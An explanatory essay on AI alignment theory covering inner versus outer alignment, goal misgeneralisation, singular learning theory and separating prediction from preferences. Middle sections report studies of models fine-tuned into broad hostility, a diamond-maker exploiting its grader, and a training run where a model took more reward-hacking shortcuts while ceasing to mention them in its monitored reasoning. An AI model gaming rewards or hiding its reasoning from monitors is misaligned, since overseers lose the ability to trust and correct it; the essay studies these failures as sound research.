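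Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objects that training can never include everything a system will meet, so this definition turns almost every error in deployment into an outer failure. Most plausible AI disasters involve a system gaining abilities that it didn't have in training. Another commenter argues that if the designers added a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input, that alone would count as an outer failure, since a system could behave well on the 0s and badly on the 1s. Wentworth replies to Ngo that training and deployment needn't be identical, but that designers must choose an architecture that copes with the differences. This makes the architecture part of the outer problem too.

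Ngo would call bad behaviour an outer failure if the training reward function, or a natural extension of it, would have rewarded that behaviour. It is an inner failure if the system has its own goal and chose the behaviour to further it. Anything else is an ordinary lack of robustness.

Hubinger judges an objective in the limit of perfect optimisation and unlimited data. An objective is outer aligned if every system that is optimal under those conditions is aligned. The unlimited data include the situations that arise in deployment, so a deceptive system would score badly on some of them and wouldn't be optimal. Under this definition, deception is always a failure of inner alignment.

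Rohin Shah, who led the maze experiments on learning people's biases, uses "outer alignment" to mean that the reward function encourages good behaviour on the training distribution, and "inner alignment" to mean that the learned policy behaves well in deployment. Shah prefers these definitions because designers can check behaviour in training, whereas under Hubinger's definition they must consider every situation that could arise.

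The table shows how the definitions apply to birth control and to two other cases from the discussion. One is a robot whose reward function gives +100 for entering lava, although the training maps contain no lava. The other is a virus that spreads quickly among the rodents of one Pacific island but not on the mainland.

| Researcher | Birth control | Reward for lava | Virus on the mainland |
|---|---|---|---|
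| Wentworth | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| Ngo | Inner, as people choose it for their own ends | Outer | Neither, as a virus has no goals |
| Hubinger | Inner | Outer | Inner, on a broad definition |
| Shah | Inner | Inner | Inner |

Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Everyone agrees about what happened to the virus, and the label doesn't help anyone prevent it. Wentworth later added a note accepting that Ngo and Hubinger use "outer alignment" for the objective alone, and restated the argument in their terms, saying that a system will be aligned if its objective is right, it generalises correctly from its training data and the optimisation is complete.

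Wentworth concludes that learned optimisers are a separate problem only if they exploit flaws in the training algorithm, since bad generalisation can occur without them. Critics in the discussion reply that people coined "inner alignment" to pick out one especially worrying kind of bad generalisation, in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal. Both could be right, because the same gap in the data could cause a harmless failure, such as a virus that doesn't spread, or a possibly harmful one, such as a capable system with the wrong goal.

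### An optimum needs a distribution

Wentworth and Hubinger also disagreed about whether unlimited data would settle what an objective means. Hubinger said that in supervised learning, where each example has a correct answer, it doesn't matter how often an example appears, because a perfect system gets every one right. Wentworth replied that this is true only if identical inputs always have the same answer. He gave the example of predicting cancer from MRI scans, which don't contain enough information to make the diagnosis certain.

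Suppose 30% of patients with a particular scan have cancer at the hospitals that supplied the training data, but 60% do at the hospital that uses the system. With the usual loss for predicting probabilities, the best prediction for that scan is 30% on the training data and 60% in deployment, even if every possible scan appears in training. The same reasoning applies to any group of different scans that a learner treats alike, and every learner has such groups.

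Wentworth is right about this, because a loss function scores individual answers, and we can't say which system is best until we know how often each case occurs. The same was true of preferences in the office drinks machine example, where comparing some pairs of drinks more often could have changed which drink the machine served. Hubinger could answer that the frequencies in deployment are what matter, but then the definition depends on a distribution as well as on the objective.

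That distribution can be hard to define. Lukas Finnveden's *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* considers how to define optimal performance for different kinds of task. In chess it's clear, because a program can check who won. If people label the data, we can ask what they would have said about a new case. But a language model such as GPT-3 learns from existing internet text, and most of the prompts it could receive don't appear in it. We therefore have to imagine additional internet text to define the best continuation for those prompts.

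Finnveden discusses several ways to do so:

- We could extend the data with a universal prior, which is a simplicity prior over all programs. Finnveden rejects this because such a prior may favour programs that predict well for a while in order to gain influence, so almost no objective would count as outer aligned.
- We could ask how people would generalise if they became very good at predicting the text, perhaps by learning the prior as Christiano proposes. Finnveden thinks it would take a good deal of alignment research to become confident in this.
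- We could consider all the ways that history might have gone since, say, the start of the internet, keep those that produced the same training text, and see what other text they contain. Finnveden finds this workable but contrived.

These could all give different answers for the same loss function and training text. "Optimal with unlimited data" therefore includes an assumption about generalisation, the kind of assumption the phrase was supposed to remove.

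An objective still has some meaning of its own. If we want a system to leave a maze, rewarding it for reaching red objects is wrong, and designers can see this by imagining a maze with a blue exit, whatever network they plan to use. So they can sometimes reject an objective without knowing anything about the training, but they can't infer from a good objective that training will produce a good system.

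### Is the split worth keeping?

Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, argues that splitting alignment into outer and inner problems turns one hard problem into two harder ones. Designers would need an objective that remains safe when a very capable system maximises it, and then a system that cares only about that objective. Turner thinks both are extremely difficult and neither is necessary.

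Turner's main example is a system meant to make diamonds. The designers build a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce, and succeed in making the system care only about the grader's estimates. The system then has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates. If one plan in 100,000 has a wildly inflated estimate, a system that considers a million plans and picks the one with the highest estimate will almost certainly pick an overrated plan. By contrast, someone who wants a fun evening may choose the plan that sounds best, but their aim is to have fun, not to find a highly rated plan.

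Turner suggests thinking of a loss function as a chisel, a tool that shapes the network but doesn't have to describe the desired result. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, so its effect depends on what the network was already doing. Designers might therefore get a system that cares about diamonds by using rewards that would be a poor definition of success. As evidence, Turner points out that human brains contain reward circuitry, but most people don't care only about stimulating it.

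This is a good objection to any plan that needs a perfect objective. It also supports the claim that only the combination of parts determines what a system learns, because the same reward would have different effects on different networks. But Turner's alternative is also hard to carry out. Designers would have to predict how a long series of rewards would change a particular network, and could no longer judge an objective by whether the outcome that maximizes it would be good. The comparison with people is only somewhat reassuring, since people's values vary widely and nobody chose them in advance.

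Steven Byrnes agrees that designers shouldn't look for two unrelated solutions, but he defends the distinction for reinforcement learners that plan using a learned estimate of future reward and whose actual reward depends only on their outward behaviour. Such a system may end up with the wrong goal because it was rewarded for doing the wrong thing, or because it did the right thing for the wrong reasons. In the second case, the reward for outward behaviour already matches what the designers want, so changing it would make matters worse. They should change something else, such as the training environment. Byrnes thinks the distinction breaks down if the reward also depends on what the system is thinking.

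### What similar objectives have taught different systems

The maze is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system receives correct feedback and remains capable in new situations, but pursues the wrong goal. In an early demonstration from 2021, Langosco, Koch and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. The reward for collecting the coin was correct, but nothing in the training data indicated whether the coin or the end of the level was what mattered.

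In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that language models can generalise in a much less obvious way. They fine-tuned models on programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a control in which the user asked for insecure code for an educational purpose. The models trained on these examples wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the stated purpose, but they did not become broadly misaligned. Both groups were trained on similar code with the same objective, which was to make the answers in the examples as probable as possible, so the difference came from the reason given for the request.

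A Bayesian reading would explain this. Suppose that a malicious assistant puts security flaws into half the code it writes for unsuspecting users, while a helpful one does so by mistake 1% of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the user asks for flawed code to show a class, both assistants would supply it, so the example leaves the odds unchanged. In this reading, the language model's earlier training supplies the prior over kinds of assistant, and the context determines what the code implies about the assistant.

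However, the educational models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when *Inoculation Prompting* tested them with a prompt about teaching a class on cybersecurity. The original model never did so with the same prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the misaligned answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds the same pattern in the model Qwen3-32B, where the rate of misaligned answers rises from 2.7% to 15.8%. The simple Bayesian reading doesn't predict this, so it is at best part of the explanation. Designers who tested only with ordinary questions could also miss most of the problem.

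The source of the code also mattered. *Conditional misalignment* compares training on outside examples with training on examples the model generated itself. When the insecure code came with no educational reason, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 57.7% of the time after training on outside examples and 28.7% of the time after training on its own. When there was an educational reason, using the model's own examples removed the hidden misalignment entirely. A team therefore can't fully judge training data without knowing which model will learn from it.

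A training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how an objective can change when it applies to slightly different data. Google wanted to discourage a model from reward hacking, which here means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task. By accident, the penalty also applied to the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

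| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that it didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, although it comes from a small run that wasn't part of any production model.

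Once the penalty on shortcuts covered the model's written reasoning, the model could avoid some of it by not mentioning shortcuts there. A team that saw only the words "penalise shortcuts" would probably approve the objective, because it sounds sensible. What the model learned may also have depended on its abilities. Cheng notes that Gemini models can control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's models can, which might make it easier for them to learn to leave shortcuts out.

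### Data and networks in singular learning theory

These experiments show that data and networks interact, but not how. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment needs a theory of this interaction. Most current alignment methods, including preference training, work by changing the data a model learns from. The data shape the network's internal computations, which determine what it does in new situations. Tests on data like the training data may not reveal which computations the network has learned.

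The paper's main example comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learners in which many settings of the weights can give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed it over more than two decades. Most of its results describe Bayesian learning, in which each region of possible weights has a posterior probability. Suppose that one region contains a simple solution and another a complex one. After n training examples, and leaving out smaller terms:

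log odds of simple over complex = n × (complex loss − simple loss) + (complex λ − simple λ) × log n

The losses are averages per example. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how complex a solution is. A simple solution has a low λ because it keeps working when many of its weights change slightly, so it occupies more of the space of possible networks. The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows much more slowly. A simple solution can therefore be more probable than a complex, more accurate one at first, but become the less probable of the two as data accumulate.

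Suppose, using invented numbers, that heading for red objects in the mazes is simpler than heading for the exit, with a λ lower by 2. Each maze with a blue exit adds 1 to the loss of the network that heads for red.

| Training mazes | Odds if every exit is red | Odds if 1 exit in 100 is blue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 to 1 for red | 3,700 to 1 for red |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 to 1 for red | 45 to 1 for red |
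| 2,000 | 4,000,000 to 1 for red | 121 to 1 for the exit |

If every exit is red, collecting more mazes makes the wrong goal more probable, whereas more cups left the odds unchanged in the tea example. Here each hypothesis covers a whole region of weights. As data accumulate, fewer weights in each region still fit well enough, and the region for the more complex hypothesis shrinks faster. Changing one maze in a hundred eventually reverses the result, although the reward function is the same in both columns.

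The formula also gives a precise reason not to study the parts in isolation. The training objective supplies the loss, but the average loss depends on the data. λ depends on both the network's architecture and the data, because it measures how efficiently a solution represents the data. If colours were hard for a different network to detect, heading for the exit might have the lower λ, and training on the same mazes would then favour the correct goal.

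Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that human values are complex, and that many training datasets will have simpler, dangerous solutions that fit almost as well. This is possible, but the theory doesn't show that the dangerous solution is simpler in any real language model. Engineers also train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step and isn't guaranteed to find the most probable region. The paper cites experiments in which the theory was still a useful guide to how structure develops during training. It also discusses the objections that understanding this development may be unnecessary for alignment or too difficult.

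*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a similar case for studying inductive bias. Its open problems include identifying which optimisers and architectures favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, and finding out whether measuring λ during training could predict when a model's honesty will change.

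## When is it better to learn facts first and apply preferences afterwards?

If data, networks and training objectives all affect one another, designers may want to keep people's preferences out of training. In this approach, called separation, a machine first learns how likely various outcomes are, and someone then combines those probabilities with preferences to choose an action.

An ideal Bayesian can always update her beliefs on the evidence without considering what she wants, then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose an X-ray suggests that a patient has a 15% risk of pneumonia. A doctor who considers a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment treats patients with a risk of at least 20%, so she doesn't treat this one. A doctor who considers it nine times as bad treats at 10% or more, so he treats the patient. Both can use the same probability despite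 their different priorities. Both would also do at least as well on average with a more informative test, provided they always respond correctly to the results.

This argument takes the beliefs as given, but a network has limited data and computing power, so its training objective affects which beliefs it learns.

### When preferences change what a network learns

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares two ways to build a system for predicting an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as pneumonia. A false positive leads to an unnecessary treatment and a false negative to a missed case. The best rule is to treat if the probability of pneumonia, q, is at least:

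threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

One way is to train the network to report q and apply the threshold afterwards. The other is to embed the costs in the training objective, by multiplying the loss by w₁ for patients who have pneumonia and by w₀ for everyone else. The network then does best by reporting a distorted score:

score = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

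If a missed case is four times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment, the threshold for treatment is a 20% risk. A network trained with weights of 4 and 1 gives a patient at that risk a score of 50%, so treating everyone who scores at least 50% selects the same patients as before. The two methods are equivalent for any relative harm if the network has the same information about patients in both cases.

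In practice, the weights also change what the network learns. Gans represents training as a choice of how informative the network's beliefs should be, which minimises:

average remaining loss + cost of learning

The remaining loss is the lowest expected loss that someone with a given belief can achieve. Its average falls as the network gets better at telling patients apart. The cost of learning represents whatever makes telling them apart difficult, such as a shortage of data, a short training run or a penalty on complexity.

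Gans's argument mainly requires that embedding preferences makes information less valuable to the learner, and more so for more informative beliefs. Mathematically, the remaining loss with preferences minus the remaining loss without them must be a convex function of q. Gans also assumes that one network's beliefs are always a more informative version of the other's.

The contraction theorem then shows that embedding preferences pulls the network's beliefs towards the average risk. Each network's beliefs minimise its own total of remaining loss and learning cost, so neither network could lower its total by adopting the other's beliefs. When we add these two inequalities, the learning costs cancel, leaving the result that the extra loss from embedding is no greater for the embedded network's beliefs than for the other network's. But under the condition, this extra loss rises with informativeness,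 so the embedded network can't be the more informative one.

The separation theorem follows, because more information never hurts someone who uses it correctly. A network trained without preferences does at least as well as one trained with them on every decision about the outcome, including the decision the second network was trained for.

Gans considers a case where the remaining loss is q(1 − q) + tq², with t ranging from 0 (no embedding) to 1 (maximum embedding). Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia. The network rules out pneumonia in some patients and flags the rest, and we can set the cost of learning so that the risk among flagged patients is 0.1 + 0.3 × (1 − t). Without embedding, the network flags 250 patients in 1,000, with a risk of 40%. With t = 0.8, it flags 625, with a risk of 16%. The table shows the total cost for three doctors who use these results as well as they can.

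| Cost of a missed case, in unnecessary treatments | Threshold | Total cost without embedding | Total cost with embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 20% | 150 | 400 |
| 9 | 10% | 150 | 525 |

In the second row, the embedded network never outputs a risk as high as 20%, so the doctor treats nobody and misses all 100 cases. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the network no longer distinguishes the patients with a 40% risk from the others.

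### How far the theorem reaches

Some ordinary weightings violate the condition. With the usual logarithmic loss, Gans proves that the condition holds only if neither weight is above 1, so the size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. The table applies the formula to three pairs of weights. In each pair, the weight on missed cases is four times the other weight.

| Weight on pneumonia | Weight on no pneumonia | Incentive to learn, compared with no weights |
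|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Stronger at every risk |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | Stronger below a risk of 20%, weaker above it |
| 1 | 0.25 | Weaker at every risk |

Only the last pair meets the condition. Multiplying both weights by four has the same effect as making learning take a quarter of the effort, so the theorem is best read as comparing objectives of similar scale. Engineers often offset this scaling by adjusting other training settings.

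The assumption that one network is simply more informative than the other is also restrictive. Suppose a small network can learn only one distinction, and could split either a low-risk group into patients with risks of 1% and 30%, or a high-risk group into patients with risks of 60% and 90%. A doctor with a threshold of 20% benefits only from the first distinction, and a loss that included the doctor's costs might lead the network to learn it. This is probably the best reason to use preferences in training, but Gans's theorem excludes it by assumption. Gans defends the assumption where a single factor, such as model size or training time, limits what a network can learn, but accepts that it can fail when several factors do. The assumption is also much harder to satisfy with more than two outcomes.

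### Experiments with X-rays and photographs

Gans builds on *Misaligned by Design*, in which Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested the two methods on chest X-rays and everyday photographs. They weighted the loss so that one class, such as pneumonia or cats, counted 99 times as much as any other. They trained one network on this weighted loss. They trained another on the ordinary loss and adjusted its predictions afterwards. They then judged both networks by the weighted loss, the same measure the first had been trained on.

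| Class with extra weight | Loss after weighted training | Loss after later adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
| Infiltration (a lung abnormality) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

These are averages over five runs. The later adjustment also led to better final classifications of pneumonia, though the two methods did equally well for some other conditions.

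Autor and colleagues explain the result by saying that a loss function gives a network two incentives, one for choosing an answer and one for learning about the case. Heavy weights correct the incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning. With weights of 99 and 1, a patient with a 10% risk of pneumonia gets a score of 92%, and one with a 50% risk gets 99%. Telling these patients apart reduces the loss only slightly, because both should get a high score anyway.

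This is good evidence that putting the right preferences into a training objective can make a system worse by those same preferences, but it isn't a direct test of Gans's theorem. The test with cats had ten classes and weights that averaged 1, so the weight on cats was about 9.2, which violates Gans's condition. Autor and colleagues also say that weighted training might give better incentives where learning is easy. Weighted training clearly beat ordinary training when nobody adjusted the predictions afterwards, so a team that might forget to adjust them would be safer with weighted training.

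### Forecasts made for one decision

Granger and Machina (2006), in *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, start from the decision and derive the loss function from the preferences, opportunities and constraints of the person who will use the forecast. They show that squared error, which many forecasters treat as a neutral choice, is appropriate only for people with unusual and rather unrealistic preferences. *Economic Forecasting* likewise argues that we can understand the value of a forecast only in relation to the decisions it guides.

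A forecaster who reports only one number clearly has to know how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a hospital is equally likely to need 80, 100 or 120 beds. The forecast that minimises squared error is 100. But if each missing bed is nine times as bad as each spare one, the hospital should prepare 120, and it can't work this out from the number 100 alone.

Gans finds the argument for decision-based losses compelling when the forecasting method is fixed, because changing the loss then affects only how people rank forecasts and act on them. The disagreement is about whether to train a network on the same loss. Someone could, without contradiction, judge a medical system by its effect on patients and still train it to report accurate probabilities.

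Even then, the designer has to choose a loss. Several losses, including squared error and the logarithmic loss, reward a network for reporting its true probabilities. Gans shows that the logarithmic loss gives a stronger incentive to learn than squared error when both have their usual scale. Under the same assumptions as before, the logarithmic loss is therefore at least as good for every later decision.

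Separation also relies on people to use the probabilities well. Gans cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists knew that an AI system's probabilities were accurate but often overrode its confident predictions with worse judgements of their own. To allow for this, Gans includes a penalty for the effort of processing information, measured in bits, and allows users to ignore the system.

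For the doctor with the 10% threshold, costs without a system are 900 per 1,000 patients. The network without embedding saves 750 but provides 226 bits of information to process, while the embedded network saves 375 and provides 73 bits.

| Cost of processing one bit | Net saving without embedding | Net saving with embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524 | 302 |
| 3 | 71 | 157 |
| 4 | 0, as the doctor ignores it | 85 |

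A less informative system can be more useful to a busy doctor, but only if the doctor has to use the network's output in its original form. Gans points out that designers could train the network without preferences and then present the results as a few risk levels or a recommendation. This would save the doctor effort without reducing what the network learns.

### Choosing among a language model's replies

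Preference training builds preferences into a language model by making high-scoring replies more common. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged, generate several replies and use a separate scorer to choose one. Gans's separation theorem applies directly only to the scorer. The theorem supports training the scorer to estimate the probability that a reply is acceptable, and only then setting the minimum probability for showing it.

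Gans proves separate results for the language model itself, using the formula for the best trained model that Korbak and colleagues interpret as a posterior. Preference training improves the model's replies on average if the reward is correct and designers know what they want, but choosing afterwards can be better if what they want may change. For example, suppose one reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for caution, and another has these scores reversed. A model trained hard enough on helpfulness gives the first reply almost every time, so a user who wants caution gets a reply that scores 0.5. A system that could still choose either reply could give that user the one that scores 0.9.

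Gans's comparison uses an ideal system that can find the best available reply. If the model writes that reply only once in 1,000 attempts, a system that generates ten replies will usually miss it. Preference training does this search in advance, which helps when users need a quick answer.

Training harder can also magnify errors in the reward. In one of Gans's examples, a model can give three replies:

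| Reply | Original probability | Chance that it is acceptable | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is reasonably accurate for the common replies but too high for the rare third reply. Before training, the average chance of an acceptable reply is 0.74. Training raises this to 0.82 when the penalty for moving away from the original model has a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 0.005, the third reply becomes the most common and the average falls to 0.55. Using a separate scorer doesn't remove the problem, because a scorer with the same error would also pick the third reply whenever it appeared. However, designers can correct a separate scorer without retraining the language model.

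### Separation as a safety measure

Some researchers want to separate prediction from preferences because they worry about what a system with goals might do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would answer questions without pursuing goals. Its world model would generate theories that explain the observations, and would estimate how probable each theory is. Its inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build an alternative to the leading companies' AI, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

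Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally define the difference between right and wrong without listing every possible case. An agent that maximised an imperfect definition could exploit its gaps. Their Scientist AI would instead serve as a guardrail for other systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit people set. Hospitals and power stations could then use the same predictor with different limits.

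A predictor could still learn to influence the world if its training rewarded the results of its predictions. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure, so a system rewarded for forecasts that come true might learn to make such forecasts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by requiring that training use a fixed set of data and never reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use it. The predictor can still learn facts about the effects of forecasts. These requirements also prevent the kind of steering that Armstrong and colleagues found in agents that learn a reward function while acting on it.

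The data would record most text as something a person said. The sentence "this bank is safe" would become "the bank's director said that this bank is safe", and the predictor would separately estimate whether the bank is safe. This should make the predictor less likely to copy people's mistakes and motives.

The 2026 paper proves that, under its assumptions:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

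R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by accident. C should be small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

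Both arguments are plausible, but neither is based on measurements of a trained system. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the text-labelling step must achieve but don't provide a finished method for it. Their result doesn't cover people who misuse the predictor, agents that others build on top of it, or dangers that the data give no reason to expect. *AI Safety* (2026) would fill some of these gaps with independent checks and operational controls. In one of its examples, an agent proposes installing a software patch, which is the kind of action the predictor would assess first.

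*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For an insulin pump, the world model might predict how doses affect blood sugar, and the specification might require the daily chance of dangerously low blood sugar to stay below one in 10,000. A doctor could change that limit without changing the world model.

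But the parts aren't fully independent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that the level of detail the world model needs depends on the specification. If the doctor also wanted to prevent tiredness, a model that covered only blood sugar would no longer be enough. The guarantee is also only as good as the world model, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that models based on sound simplifications of physical laws are still hard to build.

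*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for combining learning and verification more closely. Agents would improve their predictions as they act, while building a simpler symbolic model that a verifier can check. People could still write the specification separately from this process of learning and checking facts.

### When preferences are also facts

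All these designs need a source of preferences. In value learning, what people want is itself an unknown fact about the world, so a designer can't simply add it at the end. In Gans's account of language models, for example, whether a reply is acceptable depends on what the user intended, which nobody observes directly. A scorer that predicts acceptability therefore has to infer something about the user's preferences, even if its loss contains no weights.

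One answer is to treat values like any other unknown. The machine would form beliefs about the patient's illness and wishes together, then choose the treatment with the highest expected utility. This still separates beliefs from preferences in the classical sense, because the machine doesn't need preferences of its own to form those beliefs.

Training a machine to report accurate probabilities requires outcomes to check them against. A hospital can find out later whether a patient had pneumonia, but for treatment preferences it can observe only what the patient says and does. A machine could predict those words and actions perfectly and still be wrong about what the patient wants, so inferring preferences also depends on the prior and the human model. If the machine must also infer what the patient believes, the same choices fit many combinations of probability and utility. Bengio and colleagues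 accept a similar limit for contested moral claims. Their predictor would record who said that something was wrong, but they don't guarantee that it would discover whether the claim was true.

Correct probabilities for each possible set of values wouldn't settle the decision either, because somebody would still have to decide how to put those values on a common scale. Suppose a patient has a 14% risk of pneumonia, and the machine assigns equal probability to the patient considering a missed case four or nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If the harm of an unnecessary treatment is set to 1 under both sets of values, the average harm of a missed case is 6.5, the treatment threshold is 13.3%, and the machine should treat. If the harm of a missed case is set to 1 instead, the average harm of an unnecessary treatment is 0.18, the threshold is 15.3%, and the machine shouldn't treat.

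Learning facts first avoids this objection when people can apply their preferences themselves. A navigation app can predict the time and toll for several routes and let the driver choose, without inferring how much the driver would pay to save an hour. A doctor can choose a threshold for a diagnostic system, and a hospital can publish the threshold it uses. In each case, people can later check whether the prediction was right.

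Learning facts first also works fairly well when the specification concerns something measurable that people already agree on, such as a safe blood sugar range. A guardrail needs even less information about preferences, because it only has to recognise certain harms rather than rank every acceptable outcome.

The objection also applies to ambitious value learning, because a machine meant to improve on people's choices has to work out which ones were mistakes. Such a machine could still learn how drugs work or how long a journey takes without considering anyone's values. Its designers would then need a joint model only for the evidence about what people want, and errors in the medical or traffic predictions would be easier to find.
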